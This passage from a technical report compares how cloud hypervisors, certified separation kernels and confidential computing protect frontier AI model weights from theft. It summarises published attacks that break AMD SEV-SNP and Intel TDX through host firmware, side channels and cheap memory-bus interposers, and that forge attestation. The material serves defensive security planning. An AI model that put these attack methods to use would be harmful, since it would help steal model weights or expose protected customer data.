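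For an ordinary virtual machine, OpenHCL's main benefit is that it moves risky code out of the root partition and into the customer's own virtual machine. An attacker who exploits a bug in OpenHCL's disk translation takes over level 2 of their own virtual machine. They might steal the keys from its virtual Trusted Platform Module, but they would still have to break Hyper-V, the root partition or the card to reach another customer. The same bug in the root partition could have exposed the data of every customer on the server. Hyper-V and the root partition stay in the trusted base, though, so OpenHCL doesn't protect an ordinary guest from Microsoft.

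In a confidential virtual machine, AMD or Intel hardware keeps the host out of the guest's memory. OpenHCL then runs inside the protected area, and the customer has to trust it instead of the root partition. Phoronix's *Microsoft Open-Sources Rust-Written OpenHCL For Running Confidential Intel/AMD VMs* reports that Microsoft has published the code. Customers can therefore inspect this part of the trusted base, but not Hyper-V or the Windows host.

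### Protected KVM takes guest memory away from Linux

Android phones have the same basic problem as Google's servers. The developers of protected KVM (pKVM) explained at the KVM Forum developers' conference (2020) that ordinary KVM on Arm processors trusts the entire host kernel, which has full access to guest memory. Android's security model requires a guest's data to stay private even if an attacker takes over that kernel.

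On Arm processors, applications normally run at privilege level 0, an operating system's kernel at level 1, and a hypervisor at level 2. Android Open Source Project's *AVF architecture* describes how pKVM uses these levels. The phone's bootloader checks the kernel image and starts it at level 2. Trusted code from that image sets up pKVM, and Linux then drops itself to level 1 before loading its device drivers. A small core stays at level 2 and from then on treats Linux as untrusted.

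The core also applies stage-two translation to Linux itself. Ordinary KVM turns this translation off while the host kernel is running, so Linux can reach any page of memory. Under pKVM, Linux can reach only the pages that the core allows, and the core records the owner of every page. The life of a single page shows how this works:

1. When the phone starts, Linux owns the page, along with almost all other memory outside the core.
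2. Linux starts a protected guest and donates the page to it. The core removes the page from Linux's stage-two table and adds it to the guest's.
3. If Linux tries to read the page, the processor blocks the attempt. The core reports the fault to Linux, which either kills the responsible program or crashes.
4. The guest shuts down. The core wipes the page and then gives it back to Linux.

Linux still provides the guest's virtual disks and network cards, so they must share some memory. The guest sets aside a fixed window of shared pages and copies data in and out of it. Linux can read everything in the window, so the guest has to encrypt anything private before putting it there.

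The core must also block indirect routes to the page. Linux could tell a device to read it through direct memory access, so every device that can do this needs an IOMMU. Linux could also ask the phone's more privileged firmware to read or write the page. The core intercepts all such requests and checks the ones that share memory.

Android Open Source Project's *Security* gives the core's size as roughly 10,000 lines of code, compared with 20 million for Linux. The core is close to seL4 in size. The full trusted base is larger because it also includes the bootloader, the firmware, the IOMMUs and any modules a phone maker adds at level 2. The core doesn't encrypt guest memory, so it doesn't protect against someone who can read the memory chips directly.

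Unlike an aviation separation kernel, pKVM can create and destroy guests whenever Linux requests it. It stays small because Linux handles the complicated work of scheduling guests and emulating devices, while pKVM's core checks the ownership of each memory page. The drawback is that Linux can keep a guest from running or deprive it of memory, which a separation kernel would not allow. This seems acceptable for frontier weights, since a cloud provider can switch off a server anyway. AWS now divides the work similarly on its Arm-based Graviton5 servers, with the Nitro Isolation Engine beneath the hypervisor.

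Google's published account of Titanium doesn't mention pKVM. Android's reference version of pKVM works only on 64-bit Arm processors, and many of Google's cloud servers use Intel or AMD chips.

### What the evaluators of protected KVM tested

In August 2025, Google announced that pKVM had reached level 5, the highest of the five levels in the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms (SESIP), a scheme for connected devices (*Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software to Achieve Prestigious SESIP Level*). Level 1 relies on the developer's own assessment, while levels 4 and 5 require a rigorous evaluation (SecurityWeek, *Google Says Android pKVM Earns Highest Level of Security Assurance*).

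DEKRA, a testing company, did the evaluation, and the certification body TrustCB issued the certificate on 30 July 2025. No other product on TrustCB's public list has a stated level of 5. The certificate covers "pKVM Hypervisor Version 14-6.1", which matches Android's name for its Android 14 kernel based on Linux 6.1. TrustCB's entry doesn't name a phone or a processor.

DEKRA's *Strengthening Digital Trust for IoT Devices* (2025) states that the evaluation covered only software. DEKRA and Google first agreed on the security requirements and the scope. DEKRA then analysed the software at kernel level and built special tools for the job. Level 5 includes AVA_VAN.5, the most demanding grade of vulnerability analysis and penetration testing in Common Criteria. EAL6 and EAL7 also include this grade. Google describes the attackers at this grade as skilled and well funded, possibly with inside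 knowledge.

This is much stronger evidence than a vendor's own description because independent specialists tried to break the software, but it doesn't make pKVM equivalent to an EAL7 product. Android's developers support academic work to prove pKVM's isolation on the actual binary, but describe the proof as a goal. A software-only test also can't show that a particular phone's IOMMUs work correctly or that its maker's added modules are safe. The result doesn't apply to Google's cloud servers, whose host kernel still has the access that pKVM removes.

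### Nitro, Google Cloud and Azure compared

The table describes ordinary virtual machines unless it says otherwise. "Unknown" means that there is no clear public answer.

| | AWS Nitro | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main processor | A small hypervisor based on KVM, plus the Nitro Isolation Engine on Graviton5 | Linux with KVM; how much of the monitor remains on Titanium machines is unknown | Hyper-V, minimal Windows in the root partition, and OpenHCL inside some virtual machines |
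| Cards | Networking, storage, encryption and server management | Networking, storage and encryption on Titanium machine types | Much of networking and storage on Azure Boost machine types; the exact division is unknown |
| Can a general-purpose kernel read guest memory? | AWS says the host has no general-purpose system, but a compromised hypervisor may be able to | Yes in standard KVM; Google Cloud claims to shut out a malicious hypervisor only with Confidential Computing | Yes in standard Hyper-V; whether Azure restricts this on its current hosts is unknown |
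| Public source code | KVM, but not AWS's own hypervisor build or card firmware | Linux, KVM and Caliptra, but not Google's monitor | OpenHCL, but not Hyper-V or the Windows host |
| Outside evaluation | NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 | NCC Group reviewed Confidential Space; unknown for the ordinary KVM host | Unknown for the Azure host, Azure Boost and OpenHCL |

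## What certified separation kernels prove and the case for requiring one

In 2007, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published a standard for separation kernels that required far more than a vendor's account of its own design. The Information Assurance Directorate's *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (SKPP) is a protection profile, a Common Criteria document that sets the claims and evidence required for a whole class of products. It combines requirements from EAL6 and EAL7 with others written for the profile itself, so it claims neither level.

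### What the profile demanded

Take a machine where the Red partition may send messages to Black, but Black may never send anything back. Under the profile, the vendor had to describe the kernel that enforces this rule at five levels of detail and show that each level matched the one above:

1. The policy model states in mathematics which flows the kernel permits. Red to Black is on the list and Black to Red is not.
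2. The functional specification covers every call that a program can make to the kernel, with its parameters, effects and error messages. The vendor writes it once in a structured, readable form and once in a formal language, and has to prove that the formal version agrees with the policy model.
3. The high-level design divides the kernel into subsystems and explains how they interact.
4. The low-level design gives the algorithm of each module, in enough detail that two programmers working from it would write code that behaves the same way.
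5. The source code has to carry out that design with no further design decisions.

The profile required full mathematical proof only between neighbouring levels that are both formal, which in practice are the policy model and the formal specification. Below that, the vendor gave a structured argument that the levels matched, and the evaluators checked it. The evaluators also built the source with the vendor's tools and confirmed that the result was identical to the software they had tested.

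The kernel had to be simple enough to analyse. The vendor had to exclude functions that didn't help enforce security, and justify any unused or redundant code that remained.

The vendor also had to search systematically for covert channels, which are unintended paths that let one partition signal to another, like the count of free disk blocks in the earlier example. It had to estimate the worst-case capacity of each one. If Red can change the disk count 100 times a second, it can leak 100 bits per second. At that rate, leaking a terabyte of model weights would take about 2,500 years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take under three seconds. Slow covert channels therefore matter to a model developer mostly because they can leak keys.

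Other rules protected the product on its way to the customer. The vendor had to authenticate each delivery cryptographically and send the verification keys by a separate route. Customers also had to be able to detect someone posing as the vendor, even if the vendor had sent them nothing.

A commercial laboratory did much of the evaluation, but the profile required NSA staff to confirm the covert channel analysis, look for vulnerabilities independently and try to break in.

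In a design review, by contrast, an outside firm typically reads documents, questions the engineers and judges whether the system they describe would meet its claims. The review can expose flaws in the design but not mistakes in its implementation, because the reviewers don't compare the design with the code.

The profile left the customer the large job of deciding which partitions exist and which flows to permit. A conforming kernel will enforce a bad configuration as reliably as a good one. The Information Assurance Directorate warned that conformance alone does not give enough confidence to protect national security information in a larger system.

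### INTEGRITY-178B and its two evaluations

Green Hills Software put its INTEGRITY-178B kernel through this process. The laboratory, SAIC, finished its work in April 2008, and the NSA's testers finished theirs in August. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US Common Criteria scheme, published the result as *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008).

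The kernel has no file system, shell or user logins. A "system architect" writes a static file that lists the partitions, their memory, the links between them and the schedule. The evaluated configuration had no device drivers in the kernel. A customer who needs a driver can put it inside a partition, where a bug does less damage.

Green Hills' automated tests recorded which code they reached, so the company could check that they exercised every instruction and every branch. SAIC's evaluators reran the whole suite and added few tests of their own, mostly for the configuration tools. The NSA team then attacked the kernel with the same kinds of tools the laboratory had used, plus some it had built itself, and judged that the kernel could resist an attacker with "high attack potential".

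However, the evaluation assumed that the software in the partitions was trustworthy enough, given the data it could reach, not to exploit any covert channels in the kernel. That assumption would be hard to accept in a cloud. A customer can close most of the channels and slow the rest to any chosen rate, with some loss of performance. But NIAP noted that the figures needed for this are mostly in a report that Green Hills doesn't normally hand out.

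NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software IN-ICR750-0402-GH01_Rel INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2011) describes a second evaluation, of a newer version of the kernel on the same card. The processor's level 2 cache was switched off in this configuration, partly to stop programs from using it as a covert channel. NIAP warned that turning it back on might have serious consequences for security. In 2008, NIAP had written that the card's security didn't depend on the bus it plugs into or on other devices attached to that bus, but in 2011 it wrote that customers might have to trust some of those devices. Since the card was the same, the evaluators had apparently learned something about it between the two reports.

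Green Hills announced the 2008 result as "EAL6+" in a press release carried by Control Global, *Green Hills Software's Integrity OS gets NIAP security certification* (2008). But NIAP's report states that the product doesn't technically satisfy any EAL, because the profile replaced some of the standard requirements with its own. The label is still fair shorthand, since the profile's own comparison with EAL6 puts every standard category at the same grade or higher. Neither of NIAP's reports gives the size of the kernel's code, so a buyer can't use them to compare its size with that of seL4 or protected KVM, the small hypervisor core that Google built for Android phones.

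### PikeOS and LynxSecure

PikeOS, from the German company SYSGO, is both a separation kernel and a hypervisor, and aircraft makers are among its users. SYSGO advertises it as certified to EAL5+. That level requires semi-formal design descriptions but not the formal policy model and proofs that the American profile required, so a PikeOS certificate, unlike an INTEGRITY-178B certificate, is not evidence of such a model and proofs. Researchers have separately published formal verification work on PikeOS, and Zhao surveys several of these projects. That work adds to the case for PikeOS, but a buyer should check whether it covers the version on sale, and should also get the certificate, which names the version and processors it covers.

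It is less clear whether LynxSecure, an American separation kernel and hypervisor, has an EAL7 certificate. Zhao listed it in 2015 as one of only two separation kernels with one, along with the AAMP7G, a microprocessor with separation built into its hardware. But Green Hills Software's *Security-Critical Overview* describes INTEGRITY-178 as the "first and only" operating system to be certified against the American profile. If this is right, LynxSecure never passed an evaluation under that profile. Green Hills is a competitor, and its statement doesn't rule out a certificate outside the profile. A buyer shouldn't treat LynxSecure as an EAL7 product without seeing a certificate number and a public report, because vendors often design a product to meet a level but never complete the evaluation, and marketing material can easily obscure the difference.

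### Muen

Muen is an open-source separation kernel for Intel processors that relies on the same hardware virtualization features as cloud hypervisors. Before the machine starts, a generator program reads a description of the partitions and their schedule and produces a complete system for that one configuration, including the page tables.

This makes Muen awkward to verify, because a proof about one generated system wouldn't cover the next. Verifying the generator instead would mean working through about 41,000 lines of code not written with proofs in mind. *Verification of a Generative Separation Kernel* (Haque, D'Souza and colleagues, 2020) avoids both problems. The kernel itself barely changes between configurations, so the paper treats it as a template with blanks that the generator fills in.

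Let $Q[v]$ be the kernel with the values $v$ filled in, such as its page tables, and let $B[u]$ be the abstract specification for the same configuration. Write $L$ for the set of behaviours that a system can produce. They proved, once and for every configuration, that

$$R(u, v) \Rightarrow L(Q[v]) \subseteq L(B[u]).$$

If the filled-in values satisfy a condition $R$, the real kernel never does anything that the specification doesn't allow. A separate tool checks $R$ automatically for each configuration. Among other things, $R$ requires that the page tables not map two different addresses to the same place in physical memory unless the configuration declares a shared channel. For example, the tables pass if Red's page 4 maps to physical page 9,000 and Black's maps to 12,000, but the tool reports a fault if both map to 9,000 and no channel is declared.

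The proof took about 20,000 lines of source code and annotation. The tool confirmed 12 configurations and caught undeclared sharing in faulty ones that the researchers had planted. They found no major problems in Muen, although some of their assumptions were matters of judgement. They had to write their own software model of Intel's virtualization hardware, so the proof holds only if real processors match that model. The work was academic, and no evaluator attacked the kernel or checked how its developers deliver it.

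### The end of the profile and what a buyer can ask for

The profile was archived on 1 September 2011, after only four years, according to sec-certs' *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness*, an entry in a public database of certificates. NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* attributes the decision to difficulties with "assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity" on complex commodity platforms. One of the documents the agency published to explain the decision was about separation kernels on ordinary workstations, which are much closer to a cloud server than an avionics card is.

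Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020) reports that the agency still called separation kernels a sound choice for security-critical systems and told industry to keep referring to the profile. Work also continued in Europe, where the EU-funded certMILS project, whose participants included SYSGO, drafted a new base profile and examined how it would apply to different kernels (*White Paper MILS Community Feedback on the Separation Kernel Protection Profile Draft*).

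A buyer today can't ask for a current SKPP certificate. INTEGRITY-178B's certificate expired in July 2012, according to sec-certs' *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*. But Green Hills told Aviation Today that it still gives customers documentation and evidence at the profile's level for programmes that need the highest assurance. A buyer could require this material by contract, along with the covert channel analysis and a plan for assessing each update. An independent party would then have to examine the evidence, because the government no longer does so under this profile.

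Green Hills also pointed out that nobody had published a vulnerability in INTEGRITY-178B. This is only mildly encouraging, because far fewer outsiders can obtain and test an avionics kernel than can rent a cloud server.

Foreign certificates may not help an American buyer much. When the NSA wrote the profile, the international agreement in force required countries to recognise each other's results only up to EAL4, and the United States accepted only its own certificates for this profile.

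### seL4, proved and not certified

A kernel can earn a high-level certificate without a proof that covers its code. seL4, a small open-source kernel from Australia, is the leading example of a kernel that has such a proof but hasn't been through attack testing by a government laboratory.

Its developers completed their main proof in 2009 using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step. The proof establishes functional correctness, which means the C code never does anything the kernel's specification doesn't allow. Under the proof's assumptions, this rules out whole classes of bugs, such as writing past the end of a buffer.

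Zhao reports that the team also found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 during testing and 144 during verification. The ratio depends partly on how thoroughly the team tested first, but it supports the view that testing alone misses many bugs, even in a very small kernel.

A kernel that matches its specification can still leak if the specification permits a leak, so the team proved two further properties. In 2011 it proved integrity, which means that a program can change only what the policy lets it change. In 2013 it proved confidentiality, a form of the noninterference condition $B(X) = B(Y)$ from the first section. This property requires partitions and a schedule that stay fixed while the system runs.

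The correctness proof alone came to about 200,000 lines, or roughly 23 for each of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. It took around 20 person-years, including the time the team spent building its tools. A large cloud provider could afford such a proof for a small component but not for Linux.

The original proof assumed that the compiler, the kernel's few hundred lines of assembly code, its start-up code and the hardware were all correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler on some processors by connecting the proof to the binary. For the proof to hold, the system must also switch off devices' direct memory access, confine it with an IOMMU or trust the devices that have it.

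These proofs have two gaps that matter especially for servers. They cover a kernel running on a single core, so their guarantees don't necessarily extend to a cloud host, which has dozens. They also leave out timing, so they don't rule out a partition learning secrets from how long its own memory reads take. Researchers have worked on both problems for years. One approach to timing, called time protection, has the kernel divide up the shared caches and clear the small ones at each switch between partitions. Anyone choosing seL4 in 2026 should check exactly which processor and build each proof covers.

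### The case for requiring such a kernel

Someone with no stake in the product has checked a certified separation kernel's security claims. AWS asks its customers to rely on a whitepaper, a contract and a few outside reviews, whereas NSA staff tried to break the INTEGRITY-178B kernel themselves. For an asset that foreign intelligence services may want to steal, a test by people who do similar work is hard to replace.

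The fixed configuration may be even more valuable. On a Nitro server, a remote service can create guests, attach disks and change network rules while the server is running, so an attacker who takes over that service can misuse those legitimate commands. A static separation kernel has no such commands. If a developer separated the weights from the request handling, as in the red and black arrangement, the permitted flows would fit on a page, and an evaluator could confirm that the narrow link between the two is the only path.

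The evidence also concerns the software that ships. An update can make a once-accurate design description wrong. Under the profile, the evaluators rebuilt the tested software from source, and customers could verify that their copy matched the vendor's.

An organisation that takes RAND's security levels SL4 and SL5 seriously will find it hard to justify isolating its model weights with a layer that has had less scrutiny than a cockpit display.

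### Why few AI hosts could meet the requirement

The benefits of certification come from freezing the product, which then becomes outdated. The 2008 result applied to one software version on one card with one model of PowerPC processor, and NIAP published the next full evaluation 29 months later. Green Hills extended the certificate to a different board in 2009 through a procedure for maintaining the rating, so the process allows some changes. But AWS can replace its hypervisor under running guests whenever it finds a flaw. A provider that had to wait for an evaluator each time might leave customers exposed to a known attack to keep its certificate valid.

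The evaluated machines are also very different from an AI server, which typically has two processors with dozens of cores each, several accelerators and very fast network cards. The accelerators and network cards need large drivers and direct access to memory. A driver can go into a partition, as on INTEGRITY-178B, but the 2011 report warns that giving a partition control of some devices may mean trusting that partition. On an AI server, the partition that drives the accelerators would also hold the weights, and its software would be far larger than the kernel. Switching off a cache to close a covert channel might be tolerable in an aircraft, but it would make servers in a data centre much slower.

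The assumption about covert channels is a more basic problem. The evaluators assumed that the software in each partition could be trusted not to signal secretly to its neighbours. A cloud provider can't assume this about strangers who rent guest virtual machines, and a developer can't assume it about a request handler that an attacker may have taken over. Renting the whole server removes the strangers, but an attacker could still take over the request handler.

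For these reasons, requiring every host of frontier weights to run a certified separation kernel would come close to prohibiting hosting them on current hardware. It looks more feasible to require one only on the device that limits how much data can leave the enclosure holding the weights. That device does a job much like that of Rushby's censor. It needs no accelerators, its configuration rarely has to change, and a small kernel on a simple board could run it.

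## The case for leaving the cloud provider out of the trusted base

A company that runs a certified separation kernel on its own hardware decides when to change it, but a company that rents a server has no such control over the provider's hypervisor. A smaller hypervisor, or a proof of its correctness, makes an accidental flaw less likely, but it doesn't stop whoever controls the provider's signing process from installing a different hypervisor. Supporters of confidential computing conclude that an owner of model weights shouldn't have to trust the provider's software. They want the processor to lock the provider out and to produce evidence that the provider can't forge.

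### How the processor locks the host out

Confidential virtual machines rely on AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX hardware features. The provider's hypervisor still creates each guest, schedules it and supplies its memory.

When such a guest writes data to memory, the processor encrypts it with a key that the hypervisor never has, so a hypervisor that reads the page gets only ciphertext. Encryption alone wouldn't stop the hypervisor from overwriting the page or replacing it with another. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table of every physical page's owner and permissions, and the processor blocks writes that conflict with it. *Mior* (2026), which describes an attack on SEV-SNP, explains that the protection works only if a security processor on the AMD chip sets up this table correctly. With TDX, trusted Intel firmware called the TDX module manages the guest's page tables and keeps them encrypted in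 memory.

A provider could still start a doctored guest and wait for the developer to send it the weights. Attestation, which is signed evidence of the software a machine has started, defends against this. The processor computes a cryptographic fingerprint, called a measurement, of the software loaded at launch and signs it with a key whose certificate leads back to the chip maker. The developer's own key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the approved software. It releases the decryption key for the weights only if both checks pass.

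Large models run mostly on accelerators, so the protection has to extend to them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works with TDX. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts the PCIe link between processor and GPU and the NVLink connections between GPUs. The developer then checks a signed "quote" from the Intel processor together with a signed report from the GPU. This setup protects the weights in the processor's memory, on the links and in the GPU's memory.

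This removes the hypervisor from the trusted computing base, but much remains. *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for proving facts about models and their training, has to trust the Intel processor, the TDX module and the NVIDIA H100 GPU, and it excludes physical attacks. Some of the provider's software can also end up back in the trusted base. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examined a newer arrangement in which several customers share the switches between Blackwell GPUs. The provider's host manages those switches, and a customer can't yet verify the program that does so or the routes it has set. Encrypted links should limit the damage a bad route could do. NVIDIA's previous generation, Hopper, avoids the problem by assigning the whole group of GPUs to one customer, which is probably how a frontier developer would rent them anyway. On Hopper, compute-heavy inference ran at close to normal speed,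 while work that moved a lot of data was slower.

### AWS's answer

AWS bans operator access and also gives customers tools to keep their own administrators out and to prove which software a guest is running.

The first of these, Nitro Enclaves, arrived in 2020. An enclave is a compartment within a customer's machine that has no persistent storage or remote login. Liguori notes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that it shares neither memory nor processor cores with the guest that created it. NitroTPM followed in 2022 and gives each guest a virtual Trusted Platform Module, which records measurements as the guest starts and can lock keys to them. In September 2025, AWS released EC2 instance attestation, the most relevant of the three for serving a large model. It extends signed evidence to whole guests, including those with GPUs and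 AI chips.

Suppose a developer has encrypted a weight file with a data key, and the data key with another key held in KMS, as in the earlier storage example. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes how to release the data key only to an approved guest:

1. The developer builds a machine image, which contains all the software the guest will start with. The build also produces reference measurements of the image. Nobody signs these, but a second party can check them if the build is reproducible. *AWS Announces EC2 Instance Attestation; Day one support for NixOS* describes a tool that produces the same image bit for bit each time.
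2. The developer writes the measurements into the KMS key's policy, so that KMS will decrypt the data key only for a guest that matches. The developer's own AWS credentials authorise this rule.
3. AWS starts a guest from the image, and NitroTPM measures the software as it boots.
4. The guest creates a pair of keys and requests an attestation document that contains its measurements and its public key. AWS signs this document. The training site behind Educative's *How EC2 instance attestation replaces implied trust* gives the source as the Nitro Hypervisor, acting through the TPM.
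5. The guest sends KMS the document and the encrypted data key. If the measurements match the policy, KMS decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the guest's public key.
6. The guest recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights into memory.

In the earlier example, someone with the developer's stolen credentials could attach the encrypted disk to another guest. With this sequence, that guest would get only an encrypted file, because its measurements wouldn't match. To decrypt the file, the thief would also need permission to change the key's policy. The sequence also helps a developer whose model runs in another company's AWS account, because the developer can keep control of the key and approve only an image it has inspected.

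However, the measurements describe only how the guest started. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that a lasting change to the software shows up after the guest restarts. But an attacker who takes over the request-handling software while it is running can read the decrypted weights without changing the evidence. The developer also has to build an image that allows no logins, because AWS attests to whatever image the customer supplies.

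AWS backs its design with a contract. Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge* reproduces a service term stating that there are "no technical means or APIs available to AWS personnel" to read or copy what is on a Nitro guest. The commitment gives AWS a strong reason to keep the claim true, and a customer might recover damages if it proved false, but damages wouldn't undo the theft of a model.

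### Evidence that AWS signs about itself

In step 4, AWS signs a statement about a guest that AWS's own hypervisor controls. This is adequate for a developer worried about its own administrators or stolen credentials, but a developer worried about AWS would have to trust AWS to rely on the statement.

A malicious build of the hypervisor could sign a false attestation document for a doctored image. More simply, it could start the approved image, sign an accurate document, and copy the weights after the guest decrypts them. The measurements in that document would not expose the malicious build, because they cover only the software that the customer put in the image.

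Using KMS adds to the overlap because AWS then checks the attestation document as well as signing it. A developer can move the check to a server outside AWS, since AWS designed the document so that any party can verify it, but AWS still has to sign it.

On a confidential guest, Intel or AMD signs the statement about the guest, NVIDIA signs the one about the accelerator, and the developer's own server can check both. The chip makers are vouching for their own chips, so this arrangement still requires trust, as Wilson, a senior AWS engineer, said of confidential computing in general. But the cloud provider, which holds the machine, doesn't sign any of this evidence. If the hardware works as designed, a dishonest provider would need a chip maker's help to fake an approved guest.

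Another weakness of attestation, whoever signs it, is that it establishes which software is running but not where. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into protocols that combine attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could present evidence from a genuine machine while diverting the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. A developer's key server could therefore check a real, approved guest and then send the key to the wrong machine.

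### Software attacks by the host

Confidential computing is meant to protect against an attacker who controls the host's software. Researchers with that control have repeatedly broken SEV-SNP without touching the hardware.

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack that a team at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. The cloud provider controls the start-up firmware, and a malicious version could prevent the table that records the owner of each memory page from being set up while the processor reported that everything was fine. The host could then read and change a guest's memory and forge its attestation. AMD issued firmware updates, but in September *Mior* achieved a similar result with a different method. StackWarp, which academics at Germany's CISPA research centre disclosed in January, let a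 malicious host run code inside a confidential guest. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that AMD had released most of the fixes in 2025.

TDX guests leak information as well. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) point out that the host still shares physical hardware with the guest. Their tool, TDXRay, traces which parts of memory a protected guest uses, though it doesn't read the contents directly. In its response to the paper, also titled *TDXRay*, AMD treats such side channels as known behaviour that it doesn't claim SEV-SNP prevents. Side channels may expose model weights too. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights by tracking changes in encrypted memory.

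Despite these results, confidential guests are still better protected than ordinary ones. Even someone who fully controls the hypervisor needs an unpatched flaw to read a confidential guest's memory. A state may well know of one, but an individual employee probably doesn't, and the vendors fix many of these bugs.

### Physical attacks on encrypted memory

The vendors take a different view of attacks that need physical access to the machine. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four that place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, describes the two cheapest early ones, WireTap and Battering RAM. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Some of the attacks targeted SGX, an Intel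 system that protects part of a program instead of a whole guest.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Forged SGX attestation |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under $50 | Read and changed SGX memory; falsified attestation for SEV-SNP guests |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted a key that signs SGX and TDX attestation; recovered signing keys from a SEV-SNP guest |
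| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Read a TDX guest's memory in the default mode; forged TDX attestation |

TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the host's operating system or hypervisor. DDRop needs only one brief visit to install the device, and the rest is done in software. DDRop's effect is more limited on SEV-SNP than on TDX.

All four exploit compromises that chip makers made to encrypt very large memories. Writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so someone observing the memory can learn from the repetition. The processor also can't detect when encrypted data is out of date, so an attacker can make it accept an old version. Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers had stronger protection, but Chuang and colleagues note that it covered at most 512 megabytes. The newer designs had to cover a terabyte. Intel told the researchers that a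 microcode update can't repair the encryption engine, so a full fix will require new hardware.

In its official announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies responded to DDRop in the same way.

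The security writer Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat these systems are supposed to address. This is a fair criticism of how companies sell them, since the main attraction is that "even the cloud provider can't see your data". But the vendors' technical documents had already excluded full protection against physical attackers. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that such server designs rely on the data centre's operator for physical security. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise argues that machines in a large provider's guarded buildings resist these attacks better than machines elsewhere. That is probably true, but customers who rely on those buildings for protection are trusting the provider again.

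Guards at the provider's building also don't stop every use of these attacks. A thief can buy a server, extract its attestation key at home, and sign evidence for a guest that has no protection. Chuang and colleagues did this with TDX, and could also pass off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. A key server that relied on attestation alone would then release the key that decrypts the weights. One remedy they describe is to accept evidence only from a list of processors known to be in secure places. This seems practical for a developer that rents the same few buildings for years, though the developer would need the provider's help to draw up the list.

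### Insiders, malicious updates and legal orders

If several of a provider's employees worked together to steal a model running on Nitro, they would have to get a harmful change through AWS's review process, because no employee can put code directly on a host, as Liguori notes. If the model ran in a confidential guest, changing the hypervisor would gain them nothing unless they also knew of an unpatched flaw. They could instead recruit a technician with access to the server racks, and DDRop shows how little time the technician might need. Customers can't check for an added device, because AWS's service terms make them waive any right of physical access to its servers. A certified kernel on the developer's own premises faces the same physical threat, but the developer chooses who can enter the room.

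Internal review can't stop a malicious update that the provider itself approves, and AWS's instance attestation wouldn't reveal it, because that attestation doesn't measure the hypervisor. Confidential computing makes a malicious hypervisor update much less useful, but it requires the customer to trust the chip maker's firmware. Attestation can include the firmware's status, so a key server can refuse a processor that isn't up to date. This check works only if the chip's root secrets stay secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation on one generation of AMD server processors. Someone with that secret could make an outdated, vulnerable machine appear fully updated. If the chip maker signed a malicious update, the attestation would still look valid, because the same company controls the signatures on both the firmware and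 the attestation. With a certified kernel, the customer can compare each release with the version the evaluators rebuilt, and refuse anything else.

Legal compulsion is a different risk, because the people who carry it out may be acting lawfully and can't simply refuse. AWS's customer agreement makes an exception for complying with the law or a binding government order, though AWS promises to notify the customer unless doing so would be unlawful. Today AWS could answer an order for a guest's memory by saying that it has no way to read it. A government might then order AWS to write and sign software that can. Whether a court would allow this varies by country, but Nitro's hardware would not prevent it.

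With confidential computing, ordering the provider to install new hypervisor software wouldn't be enough. The authorities could also demand access to the machine, which De Meulemeester and colleagues list as one of the ways an attacker might install their device, or approach the chip maker. AWS, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so dividing trust among them gives less protection from the United States government than from a foreign one. A foreign government with a data centre on its territory would have access to the building but not to the chip maker's signing keys, though cheap physical attacks reduce even that disadvantage. A developer worried about a particular state therefore has to consider where the servers are as well as how they isolate guests. If the developer owns the servers and the building, the state would normally have to order the developer itself to change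 the software, and the developer could challenge the order before anyone touched the weights.

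## What independent reviewers of Nitro examined

Developers who rent servers from AWS can't inspect its buildings or read its hypervisor's code, so they depend on outsiders who have looked more closely. Two security consultancies have published detailed work on Nitro. AWS hired the British firm NCC Group to assess its promise that staff can't reach customer data. Trail of Bits studied Nitro Enclaves on its own initiative, mostly from a customer's position.

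### Seven claims about staff access

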